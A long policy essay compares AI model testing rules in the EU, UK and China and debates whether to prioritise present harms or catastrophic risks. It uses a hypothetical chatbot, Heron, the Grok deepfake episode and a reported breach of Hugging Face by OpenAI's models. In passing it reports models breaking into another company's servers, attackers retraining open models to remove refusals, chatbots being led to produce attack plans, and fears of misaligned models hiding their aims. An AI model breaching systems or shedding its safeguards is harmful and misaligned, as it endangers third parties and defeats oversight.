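The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether frontier models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons. It also checks them for signs that they could escape human control and for weaknesses in their safeguards, and it studies criminal misuse and the ways AI influences people. Discrimination is outside its focus, as the government made clear in 2025 when it changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute.

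UK AISI can't block a launch because no law gives it that power. The chairs of the EU's Code cited it as an example of how to hire experts, but remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". It also depends on developers for access, which is why September's reports about OpenAI and Anthropic matter. If the institute found that Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could warn the company and ministers, but the company could still launch the model.

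Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not introduced a bill by September 2026. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said ministers had described the planned law as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes pressed for a law covering every sector in the House of Lords in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

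Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to a similar view after an inquiry described in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. On 14 September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A woman rejected by a Heron-based hiring tool might have a complaint for both the equality and the data-protection regulator, and neither would have tested the model. A single regulator could close such gaps, but the existing ones told the committee that they also needed more money and closer cooperation, which a new law would not provide by itself.

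Two weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued for a different priority. He wanted countries to "harden" and build their defences. He was responding to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient," Narayan said (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

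Narayan said he was concentrating on today's risks and doubted the chain of reasoning that leads to human extinction. But the risks he named were cyberattacks, biochemical threats and models that go beyond their instructions, all of which other people discuss as catastrophic risks. He was rejecting the most extreme outcome, and his list left out fraud and discrimination.

His argument suits a country that cannot stop a release. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer whether the attacker uses Heron, a foreign model or one that a criminal has downloaded and altered. But defences take years to build, and officials need to know what new models can do to decide which defences to build first. Defences also offer much less protection against sexual deepfakes, because nothing like a software patch can protect a teenager whose classmates have her photograph.

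### A British law on testing for child abuse imagery

Developers in Britain have been unable to test thoroughly whether their models can make child sexual abuse images, because creating or possessing such an image is a crime even for a tester. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to do this testing without committing an offence. When the government proposed the change, DIGIT reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, had taken down 426 pieces of it between January and October 2025, twice as many as the year before. Depictions of children under about two had risen from 5 to 92.

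The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). A charity with expertise in child abuse could therefore examine Heron's photo editor before release, and the developer could fix any problems the charity found before there were victims.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to permit charities and technology firms to test. This is more limited than DIGIT's report that the government had "approved" them to do so. The power doesn't require anyone to test, so a developer that would rather not know the results can decline. The EU has taken nearly the opposite approach. It penalises companies that sell products without adequate safeguards, but whether testers may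 create illegal images to check those safeguards depends partly on each member state's criminal law.

### China's assessment and filing rules

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public on the mainland. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, the company must assess its security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials also put questions to the model themselves before they accept a filing, so the procedure works much like licensing. The procedure does not apply to research or to a company's internal use of a model.

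A Chinese standards committee wrote the *Basic Security Requirements* of February 2024 and later developed them into a national standard. They list 31 risks that companies must check for, in five groups. The first group is mostly political, including subverting the state and damaging the country's image, but it also covers terrorism and pornography. The second is discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. The other three are commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

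A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. Testers try at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse. To stop companies from blocking every difficult topic, the requirements also limit refusals to 5% of a sample of harmless questions.

In China, Heron would therefore have to be tested for discrimination, which neither the EU nor the UK requires of a general-purpose model. But a pass mark of 90% makes sense only for harms that depend on how often a model goes wrong. If one answer in a thousand gave a novice the missing step in making a pathogen, Heron could pass easily and still be extremely dangerous. None of the 31 risks is specific to biological weapons, although broad headings such as national security and terrorism might cover some dangerous answers.

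In April 2026, the CAC and four other Chinese agencies issued rules that address emotional dependence on AI. The rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to AI that imitates a human companion, and Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and take emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. An official account, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), lists national security among the rules' aims, alongside protecting individuals.

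The final version of China's companion AI rules covers only services that offer sustained emotional interaction, which leaves out customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. That line is hard to draw for a general chatbot, because a lonely fifteen-year-old may ask it for help with algebra and then talk to it about her parents until midnight. Separate measures from March 2026 may bring such a product under review earlier. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and that outside experts must also review some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

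Chinese officials discuss weapons and loss of control mainly in non-binding documents. Version 2.0 of the national *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that advanced systems might escape human control. It recommends precautions against both, but a company can have its chatbot accepted without showing that it has followed them.

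### The same chatbot in all three places

The table shows what Heron's developer would have to do before it could launch its chatbot, with the photo editor included, in all three places on the same day in December 2026.

| Question | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent the launch? | The developer, under its own criteria; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | No AI regulator | The CAC |
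| Help with pathogens or hacking | Compulsory assessment | Voluntary tests by UK AISI | No specific test; non-binding advice |
| Loss of control | Compulsory assessment | Voluntary tests by UK AISI | Non-binding advice |
| Sexual deepfakes | Adequate safeguards | No duty to test; ministers can authorise testers | Tests for pornography and violations of personal rights |
| Discrimination | The developer must consider it but may rule it out as a systemic risk | No test | Compulsory test questions |
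| A teenager's dependence on the chatbot | The developer must consider public mental health | No test | Possible ethics review; duties after launch if the service counts as a companion |

The developer would probably find it hardest to launch in China, where officials can hold up the release over what the chatbot says about the government. The Chinese version would not necessarily be the safest, because the EU demands much more evidence about pathogens and loss of control, even though it lets the company make the final decision. In Britain the developer could launch without showing the model to any public body, but it could get expert advice on hacking or biological weapons risks from UK AISI if it wanted.

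The three jurisdictions differ in other ways if the developer publishes Heron's weights. The EU's duties on models with systemic risk still apply, and the Code suggests that a developer might hold the weights back at first while it monitors a more limited release. In China, whoever offers a service to the public must file, so a developer can publish weights for foreigners to download without putting a chatbot through the assessment. Britain has no rule for either case, and UK AISI may not see the model before its public release.

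## The case for putting present harms first

In the United States and Britain, government testers concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the EU's compulsory assessments cover many of the same risks. Many researchers and campaigners think these priorities are wrong. They would examine how Heron would affect the people AI already hurts, such as job applicants, pupils and patients, before examining whether it could help a terrorist.

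People who would put present harms first disagree about whether catastrophe is a real possibility. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, dismiss it as a "fantasy" in their 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, is more moderate. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious, but objects to the "outsized attention" given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most mental work as well as a person, while existing models need governing. The moderate position is easier to defend, because its supporters need to show only that governments neglect present harms, not that catastrophe is impossible.

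### Known cases and forecasts

Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail because a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a thief in a state he had never visited, according to The Boston Globe's *AI’s future worries us. So does AI’s present* (2023). A hearing report from the New York State Senate (2026) mentions a class action accusing the software company Workday of discrimination in screening CVs, as well as reports that chatbots have driven vulnerable users towards self-harm. The Workday claim is only an allegation, but a court can examine the software, the applicants and the decisions to work out whether the software caused the alleged discrimination.

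Nobody can examine human extinction the way they can examine harms that are already happening. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of AI companies. She argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she says in a Bloomberg interview listed in AI Now's *Related Press*.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are a poor substitute for actual cases of harm. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes two forecasting exercises that the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses in a book on prediction. In one, nine forecasters put the chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In the other, 89 experts and forecasters with good records put the chance that it will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%. The second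 group gave a far lower probability to a much less extreme event, and the extra century in the first question seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Véliz concludes that the forecasters are "clueless".

*Nature* made a similar argument in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It also argued that such talk encourages countries to race, which suits technology firms, and leaves the discussion to a narrow group of executives and engineers. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the editorial ignored the consequences of being wrong. Preparing for a catastrophe that never comes wastes money and attention, but a government that fails to prepare for a real one may have no chance to correct the mistake.

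The lack of past cases is also weak evidence about new abilities, because the record covers only what older models did. In late 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) called the case for existential danger "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". The following July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Khlaaf argues that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the models well before they reached Hugging Face's data. She may well be right, but engineers can guard against a danger only if someone takes it seriously before it occurs. The breach shows that "this has never happened" can quickly stop being true, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

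A similar problem affects a survey cited in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026. In any case, a model does not need general intelligence to help someone grow a pathogen.

The documented cases are also a limited guide to testing before release, because Reid's arrest and the Workday suit both involve specialised software. Even a perfect examination of Heron would not have helped Reid or the job applicants. The cases are good evidence for regulating the police and employers who use AI, but weaker evidence for moving Heron's testers from virology to discrimination, unless employers start building their hiring tools on models like Heron.

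### Who gets hurt

Hanna and Bender want policymakers to consider who loses when institutions hand decisions to software. They name poor people, and Black and Indigenous families whom the authorities already police heavily. They also include the contractors who do the often traumatic and badly paid work of labeling disturbing material so that chatbots can avoid producing it.

People harmed by biased AI systems have few ways to make anyone listen. A bank that suffers a cyberattack can call a minister, hire experts and sue, while a woman whose application a hiring tool rejects may not know that software made the decision. If testers respond to whoever complains most effectively, they will look for security holes long before they look for bias, even if the bias does more damage in total.

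Véliz sees the same imbalance in catastrophic risk. She compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008, because the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Safety advocates would agree with her. The imbalance of power is therefore a good reason to give the public more say over AI, but it is not by itself a reason to prioritize fraud over pathogens.

Some of the worst present harms come from systems that do what their owners want. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and other software to track them to their family homes. The army disputed his account. If he is right, a test for loss of control would have found nothing wrong with Lavender. Rules on public release would not have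 applied either, because the army never offered it to the public.

### Who defines safety

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. AI Now argues in *The AGI Mythology* that warnings of extinction therefore help the industry they are meant to restrain. It says these warnings draw investment, encourage a race with China and reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. It also says they make engineers the experts on everything, so that nurses lose their say over AI in hospitals and parents lose theirs over facial recognition in schools.

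Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) take this argument further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Engineers of safety-critical systems, such as those used in defence, normally work to established limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing these methods with vague alternatives that make it easier to adopt military AI. The charge has some support, since few developers' frameworks state a numerical limit on risk and the White House accord of September 2026 leaves the companies to work out most of its standards together.

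AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* offers historical evidence. American policy documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of an open letter about extinction. The dates fit the claim that industry changed the subject, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that officials changed their minds about what AI could do after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

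These warnings may be true even if companies benefit from them. A firm that sells flood barriers has a reason to exaggerate the danger of floods, but the way to assess that danger is to study the river. The benefit to AI companies is also uncertain. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that talk of extinction has led politicians to call for pauses, just as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* complains that most commentators overlook a third possibility, that the people giving these warnings are sincere but wrong.

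Suspicion about motives does not support any particular policy either. David Sacks, who lobbied against the May draft of Trump's order, also accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suit it, but he wants fewer rules, whereas Bender and AI Now want more. A company's motives do affect how far to trust its tests. If Heron's developer gains from a frightening result on hacking and loses from an embarrassing one on discrimination, someone else should check both.

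### What rules for present harms would build

An agency that investigates biased hiring tools needs the power to demand a company's records, staff who can read them, and a way for the public to report problems. It could later use all of these to investigate a model with dangerous abilities. A government that waits for catastrophic risk to become clear would have to create such an agency in a hurry, probably with the industry's help.

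Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously accept this argument. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote in 2023 that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In the Boston Globe article, research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a well-known statement on extinction, traced both kinds of harm to companies' incentives to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. A law that makes developers pay for the damage they do would address those incentives, whether the damage was a wrongful arrest or a cyberattack.

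Some of this capacity would not transfer to catastrophic risks. An expert in employment law cannot judge whether Heron's advice on growing a virus is accurate. More seriously, agencies that deal with frequent harms learn from their failures, but some catastrophes would leave them no chance to try again.

Pandemics show that existing institutions can neglect a rare danger for years. Health ministries handle illness every day, and since the 2009 swine flu at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have told governments how to prepare for a pandemic. According to AI as Normal Technology, governments never carried out most of the recommendations, apparently because voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation. An agency for present harms would make a good foundation, but legislators would also have to give it an explicit duty to prepare for catastrophes and money reserved for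 that purpose.

### The objection from poorer countries

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so a few governments and companies can largely decide which dangers matter. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) warn that without a global agreement, AI rules will favour rich countries and their companies, and poorer countries will have to accept rules written by others. They add that people's idea of the worst case depends partly on their culture.

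Critics of existential framing can add that engineers in San Francisco may most fear a machine that escapes human control, while people in a country with few moderators who speak their language may have more reason to fear AI-written incitement before an election. If American officials choose the tests, they will ask Heron many questions about hacking and few, if any, in Hausa or Amharic.

Restrictions can also leave some countries without access. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, objects that a group of large companies proposing to slow down assumes it has the right to set the pace for everyone else. Staged access raises the same problem. If American banks get Heron first so they can repair their software, a bank in Nairobi has to wait, even though hackers can attack it just as easily.

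But poorer countries also have good reason to want testing for catastrophic risks, since an engineered pathogen would probably kill a larger share of people where hospitals are scarce. The objection is a stronger argument for giving these countries a vote on what to test, and early access to the defences, than for testing less for weapons.

### Security agencies as testers

Many of these critics welcomed the Trump administration's sudden interest in testing but objected to its choice of testers. *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026), from the New York research institute Data & Society, responded to early reports of the plan in May. It argued that laboratory tests of a few "frontier" models could not protect people without audits and monitoring of products in use. It also pointed out that the proposed working group included only government and industry, leaving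 out independent researchers, unions, consumer groups and the communities that AI affects.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that intelligence agencies would look for national security risks and leave out privacy and the reliability of information. She also doubted CAISI's independence, because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She proposed a network of university and non-profit laboratories, with their own computers and secure funding, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. The network would be expensive, and the laboratories would need companies' permission, or a law, to see unreleased models.

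The June order, which lets the NSA decide which models it covers, bore out much of this criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that the order does not address the mass collection of personal information to train models. The article also mentions news from days after the signing that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

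There is a reasonable case for keeping some test results secret, since a detailed report on how Heron breaks into power stations would help anyone who wanted to do the same. That reason does not apply to results on bias, privacy or sexual deepfakes. Publishing how often Heron complies with requests to undress people in photographs would help parents, schools and competitors far more than it would help abusers, who can find out by making the requests themselves.

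### Grok in January 2026

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the general-purpose chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. When a woman posted a photograph of herself, a stranger could reply telling Grok to put her in a bikini or something more revealing, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The three million includes sexualised images of all kinds, so the number of victims is unknown.

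On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. On 14 January X announced that it was stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

A tester could have found the basic fault in an afternoon, using photographs of consenting adults and the same short requests that users later typed. There had also been a public warning in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge found that xAI's video tool would produce topless footage of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Testing with images of children would have been harder because a failed test might itself create an illegal image, which is the problem Britain's new law addresses.

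Other parts of the harm depended on the product. A test of the model alone would have shown that Grok could make such pictures, but not that strangers would compete to humiliate the same woman under her own post. Testers also could not have known in advance how fast the habit would spread, or which new wordings users would invent once xAI blocked the obvious ones. A limited release to a few thousand users might have revealed some of this in time to act, if someone at the company was reading the complaints and had the authority to switch the feature off.

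Grok's failure required no frontier capability, since nudify apps already made sexual deepfakes. One of Heron's twelve testers could test for such a failure in a day and spend the rest of the three months on virology. xAI's later agreement with CAISI is unlikely to prevent a repeat, because sexual deepfakes fall outside CAISI's core work.

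## The case for putting catastrophic risks first

About two weeks after users found that Grok would digitally undress people in photographs, X announced a fix. Nobody can take back the pictures, but xAI could repair the fault and other developers could learn from it. People who would put catastrophic risks first worry about disasters that would leave nobody able to repair the fault or learn from it. They argue that society therefore cannot rely on trial and error, and that markets and courts will not guard against such disasters. They conclude that governments should devote their scarce testing time to the "tail", meaning improbable but enormous losses.

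### Losses that leave no second chance

Pilots and surgeons work through checklists because earlier crews and surgical teams forgot things and people died. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) points out in *Big bang, low bar* that new risks do not allow this kind of trial and error. Suppose Heron coached someone through making a contagious virus. By the time investigators traced the outbreak to Heron, the virus might have killed people on every continent, and fixing Heron would not stop the virus from spreading.

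The argument from irreversibility doesn't apply to every disaster that counts as a catastrophe. An attack that killed 60 people or did $2 billion of damage would exceed California's threshold for catastrophe, but a country could recover from it and then tighten its rules. Some safety advocates expect that sequence. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, guesses that Congress will need another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face breach before it can pass strong rules over a presidential veto, and he wants people to draft the laws now. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason to test for pathogens and loss of control than for hacking, since engineers can usually rebuild a computer system.

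Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, whatever the model can do. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. Testers who examine only the version a developer plans to publish will therefore miss much of what people can do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, recommends worst-case tests that include deliberate retraining. Testers following this recommendation would train away Heron's refusals before asking it about virology.

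Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated July's breach, commercial models refused to analyse records of the attack because the records contained real malicious code. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). That is a good reason for defenders to keep a capable open model ready, as Hugging Face recommended, but it doesn't show that developers should publish every new model. The irreversibility of open release also isn't a reason to put catastrophic risks first, since releasing an open model that makes sexual deepfakes is equally irreversible.

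### What markets and courts leave to governments

An insurer that pays fraud claims every week can work out what fraud costs and charge careless customers more, but it has no such record for rare disasters. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had barely changed this practice. After insured losses of $32.5 billion in 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers could pull back in a similar way after an AI catastrophe, causing further damage if companies stopped using AI because they could not insure it.

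Courts can't make a company pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims will recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to prevent damage on that scale.

Governments can make insurance markets work better than they did in 2001. The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But to make these estimates, insurers would need testers to find out what the models can do.

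Markets and courts also fail many victims of smaller harms, such as job applicants who never learn that biased software rejected them. The better argument for having government testers focus on catastrophic risks is that few others can test for them. A consumer group can check whether Heron will make fake nudes from photographs of people, but it cannot safely or legally check whether Heron's instructions for a nerve agent are correct.

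### Price's low bar

Price's principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than an unnecessary examination. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, the burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Price therefore puts the heavier burden on those who would set aside the risk of extinction.

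Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that the arguments for an AI catastrophe are wrong, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% if they are right. That leaves one chance in 10,000, a thousand times the airline figure. The comparison is very rough, because airlines make millions of flights and humanity may develop advanced AI only once, but the sceptic has good reason to want somebody to investigate.

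Price thinks governments need to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, and that concentrating on only one would hamper them. His principle explains why virology deserves some of Heron's twelve testers even if disaster is unlikely, but it doesn't show that virology deserves nine of them.

### From investigation to restriction

Emergency rooms also show the limits of this principle. Doctors give most people with chest pain a quick heart test but operate on very few of them, because surgery can kill a healthy person. Similarly, limited evidence is enough to justify testing Heron's knowledge of viruses, and probably a law requiring the developer to allow the tests, because testing is a small burden compared with the possible loss. Withholding Heron would place a much larger burden on its users, so it requires stronger evidence.

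Drastic action against a feared catastrophe can itself be disastrous. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. Delaying a chatbot is very different from invading a country, but the Iraq war shows that the size of a feared loss cannot justify an action without good evidence that the threat exists.

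Price considers the objection that his principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed that a big enough disaster might follow. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who demands a wallet in return for an improbable but astronomical reward. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on experts, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

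That reply depends on forecasts that vary enormously, as Véliz's examples show. A sceptic can also object that a disaster isn't likely just because its probability can't be zero, since the same could be said of any disaster. The answer is to ask for evidence about a particular danger, such as Heron's score on a virology test, rather than rely on a story in which some future AI secretly takes over the world's factories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly accepts that extinction scenarios deserve examination but warns against treating them as established forecasts.

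Price's principle can also count against a restriction. If there is a small chance that Heron would help scientists stop a natural pandemic, withholding it also carries a small chance of an enormous loss. But a company can reverse a delay and cannot reverse an open release, which favours caution. If another month of tests would show whether Heron can guide a novice, the company can wait, lose a month of use, and still launch afterwards. This is a good argument for short delays that will produce an answer, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban.

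### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Some critics complain that safety advocates dwell on extinction and neglect more plausible catastrophes. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives the example of a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

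Casper and his co-authors consider a far smaller catastrophe in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the Belfer Center published in October 2026. A pre-mortem imagines a failure before it happens and works backwards to the decisions that might cause it. They use the same thresholds as California's law (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). They focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and end with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

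Casper thinks such an attack will probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. With a closed model, the attacker has to word requests to get past the safeguards. With an open one, the attacker can use it as it is, retrain it, or download a version that someone else has already modified to remove its refusals. Open models have fairly reliably trailed closed ones by about six months, so in October Casper thought an open model might match Mythos 5 at hacking by around Christmas.

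Casper recommends that developers of closed models use several layers of protection. They should decide which abilities a model needs and filter much of the hazardous biology out of its training data. They should then train it to refuse harmful requests however people word them, which at the highest standard takes more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips. They should also monitor requests, answers and long sequences of actions, and quietly restrict users who keep asking about biological hazards. Casper considers a model with all these layers very secure, though not perfectly so. Open models have far fewer reliable safeguards. His advice therefore supports releasing a closed model like Heron with strong safeguards more than withholding it.

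The history of terrorism gives some reason to doubt that a catastrophic attack is close. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a report on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Groups under pressure prefer cheap methods they know will work. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* therefore predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, writes that the threat from such weapons has long been exaggerated, but fears that AI and gene editing may change this, because educated terrorists will probably be able to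 make pathogens their predecessors could not.

So far, AI has mostly helped terrorists with ordinary weapons. In interviews for Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram described using leading models to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. The article also reports that in November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings.

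These cases suggest that testers who look only for the most exotic weapons will miss a more likely route to mass killing. A bomb that killed 60 people would exceed the pre-mortem's casualty threshold, yet bomb-making falls outside CAISI's core work. Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI companies treat conventional threats as about as important as biological, chemical and nuclear ones. That would be a sensible change for people who put catastrophe first, because deaths from a bombing matter as much as deaths from a virus.

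### Objections to the present American system

Many safety advocates object that testing is voluntary. Nat Purser's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), she warns that models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Under a voluntary system, a company can refuse access when it has the most to hide. Defenders of the system can reply that officials set it up within months, while a law would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and then the president's signature. Companies may also help testers more willingly when nobody forces them to. These are good reasons to start with voluntary testing, but a law could require a minimum and still let companies do more.

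Testing agencies also cannot block a release. The physicist Max Tegmark told a panel that American AI is less regulated than sandwiches. A health inspector can close a dirty sandwich shop, but CAISI couldn't stop the launch of Heron even if its testers found a severe danger.

The best defence of the present system is that the tests aren't good enough to justify a veto. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An agency would soon block most frontier models if it stopped every one it could not clear, and hardly any if it required proof of danger, so a law would have to say how much doubt is acceptable. But the government has already shown, with its export controls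 on Anthropic's models, that it can take a product off the market without publishing such a standard. A veto power with written limits might therefore restrain officials more than the present system does.

Thirty days is a short time to study some dangers. To find out whether Heron helps beginners in a laboratory, researchers would have to recruit volunteers, give half of them Heron and watch both groups work for weeks. But the federal review is mainly about hacking, which testers can examine much faster, and a longer review would delay access for the banks and utilities that need to repair their software. For biology, starting earlier would be better than extending the review. The developer could give testers unfinished versions of Heron during training and use the last month to check what had changed.

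Safety advocates can also complain that the June order focuses mainly on hacking. Officials can reasonably answer that the evidence on hacking is the clearest. Casper describes the strongest models as "very superhumanly good" at persistent cyberattacks but is less certain about biology and chemistry, where researchers publish less. Price's principle, however, suggests different priorities. A pandemic could be far larger than a cyberattack and much harder to reverse, so uncertainty about biology is a reason to investigate it more. CAISI's voluntary tests provide only part of that investigation.

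A check at public release also misses what happens inside the company, where the Hugging Face breach began. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their own oversight, and it calls for outside authorities to be informed when an internal deployment crosses a regulatory threshold. Wiblin cites evidence that companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. A model could then do its riskiest work, designing its successor, before the public knew the model existed.

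Breakthrough Journal replies that every high-profile incident has involved models in conditions meant to test their limits, much as test pilots push a prototype to extremes. It sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, in released models with reasonable safeguards. That is a fair warning against assuming that a released chatbot will behave like a model in a hacking test. But test pilots try not to endanger bystanders, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, so the comparison is a better argument for outside checks on internal testing than against them.

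### Mandatory testing, a pause or a ban

Purser's compulsory audits would let companies keep building more powerful models. Wiblin would go further and slow the race while models are around human level, so that developers have time to check the models' behaviour and work. He thinks that without that time, companies will more likely than not build superintelligence that is misaligned and can hide it.

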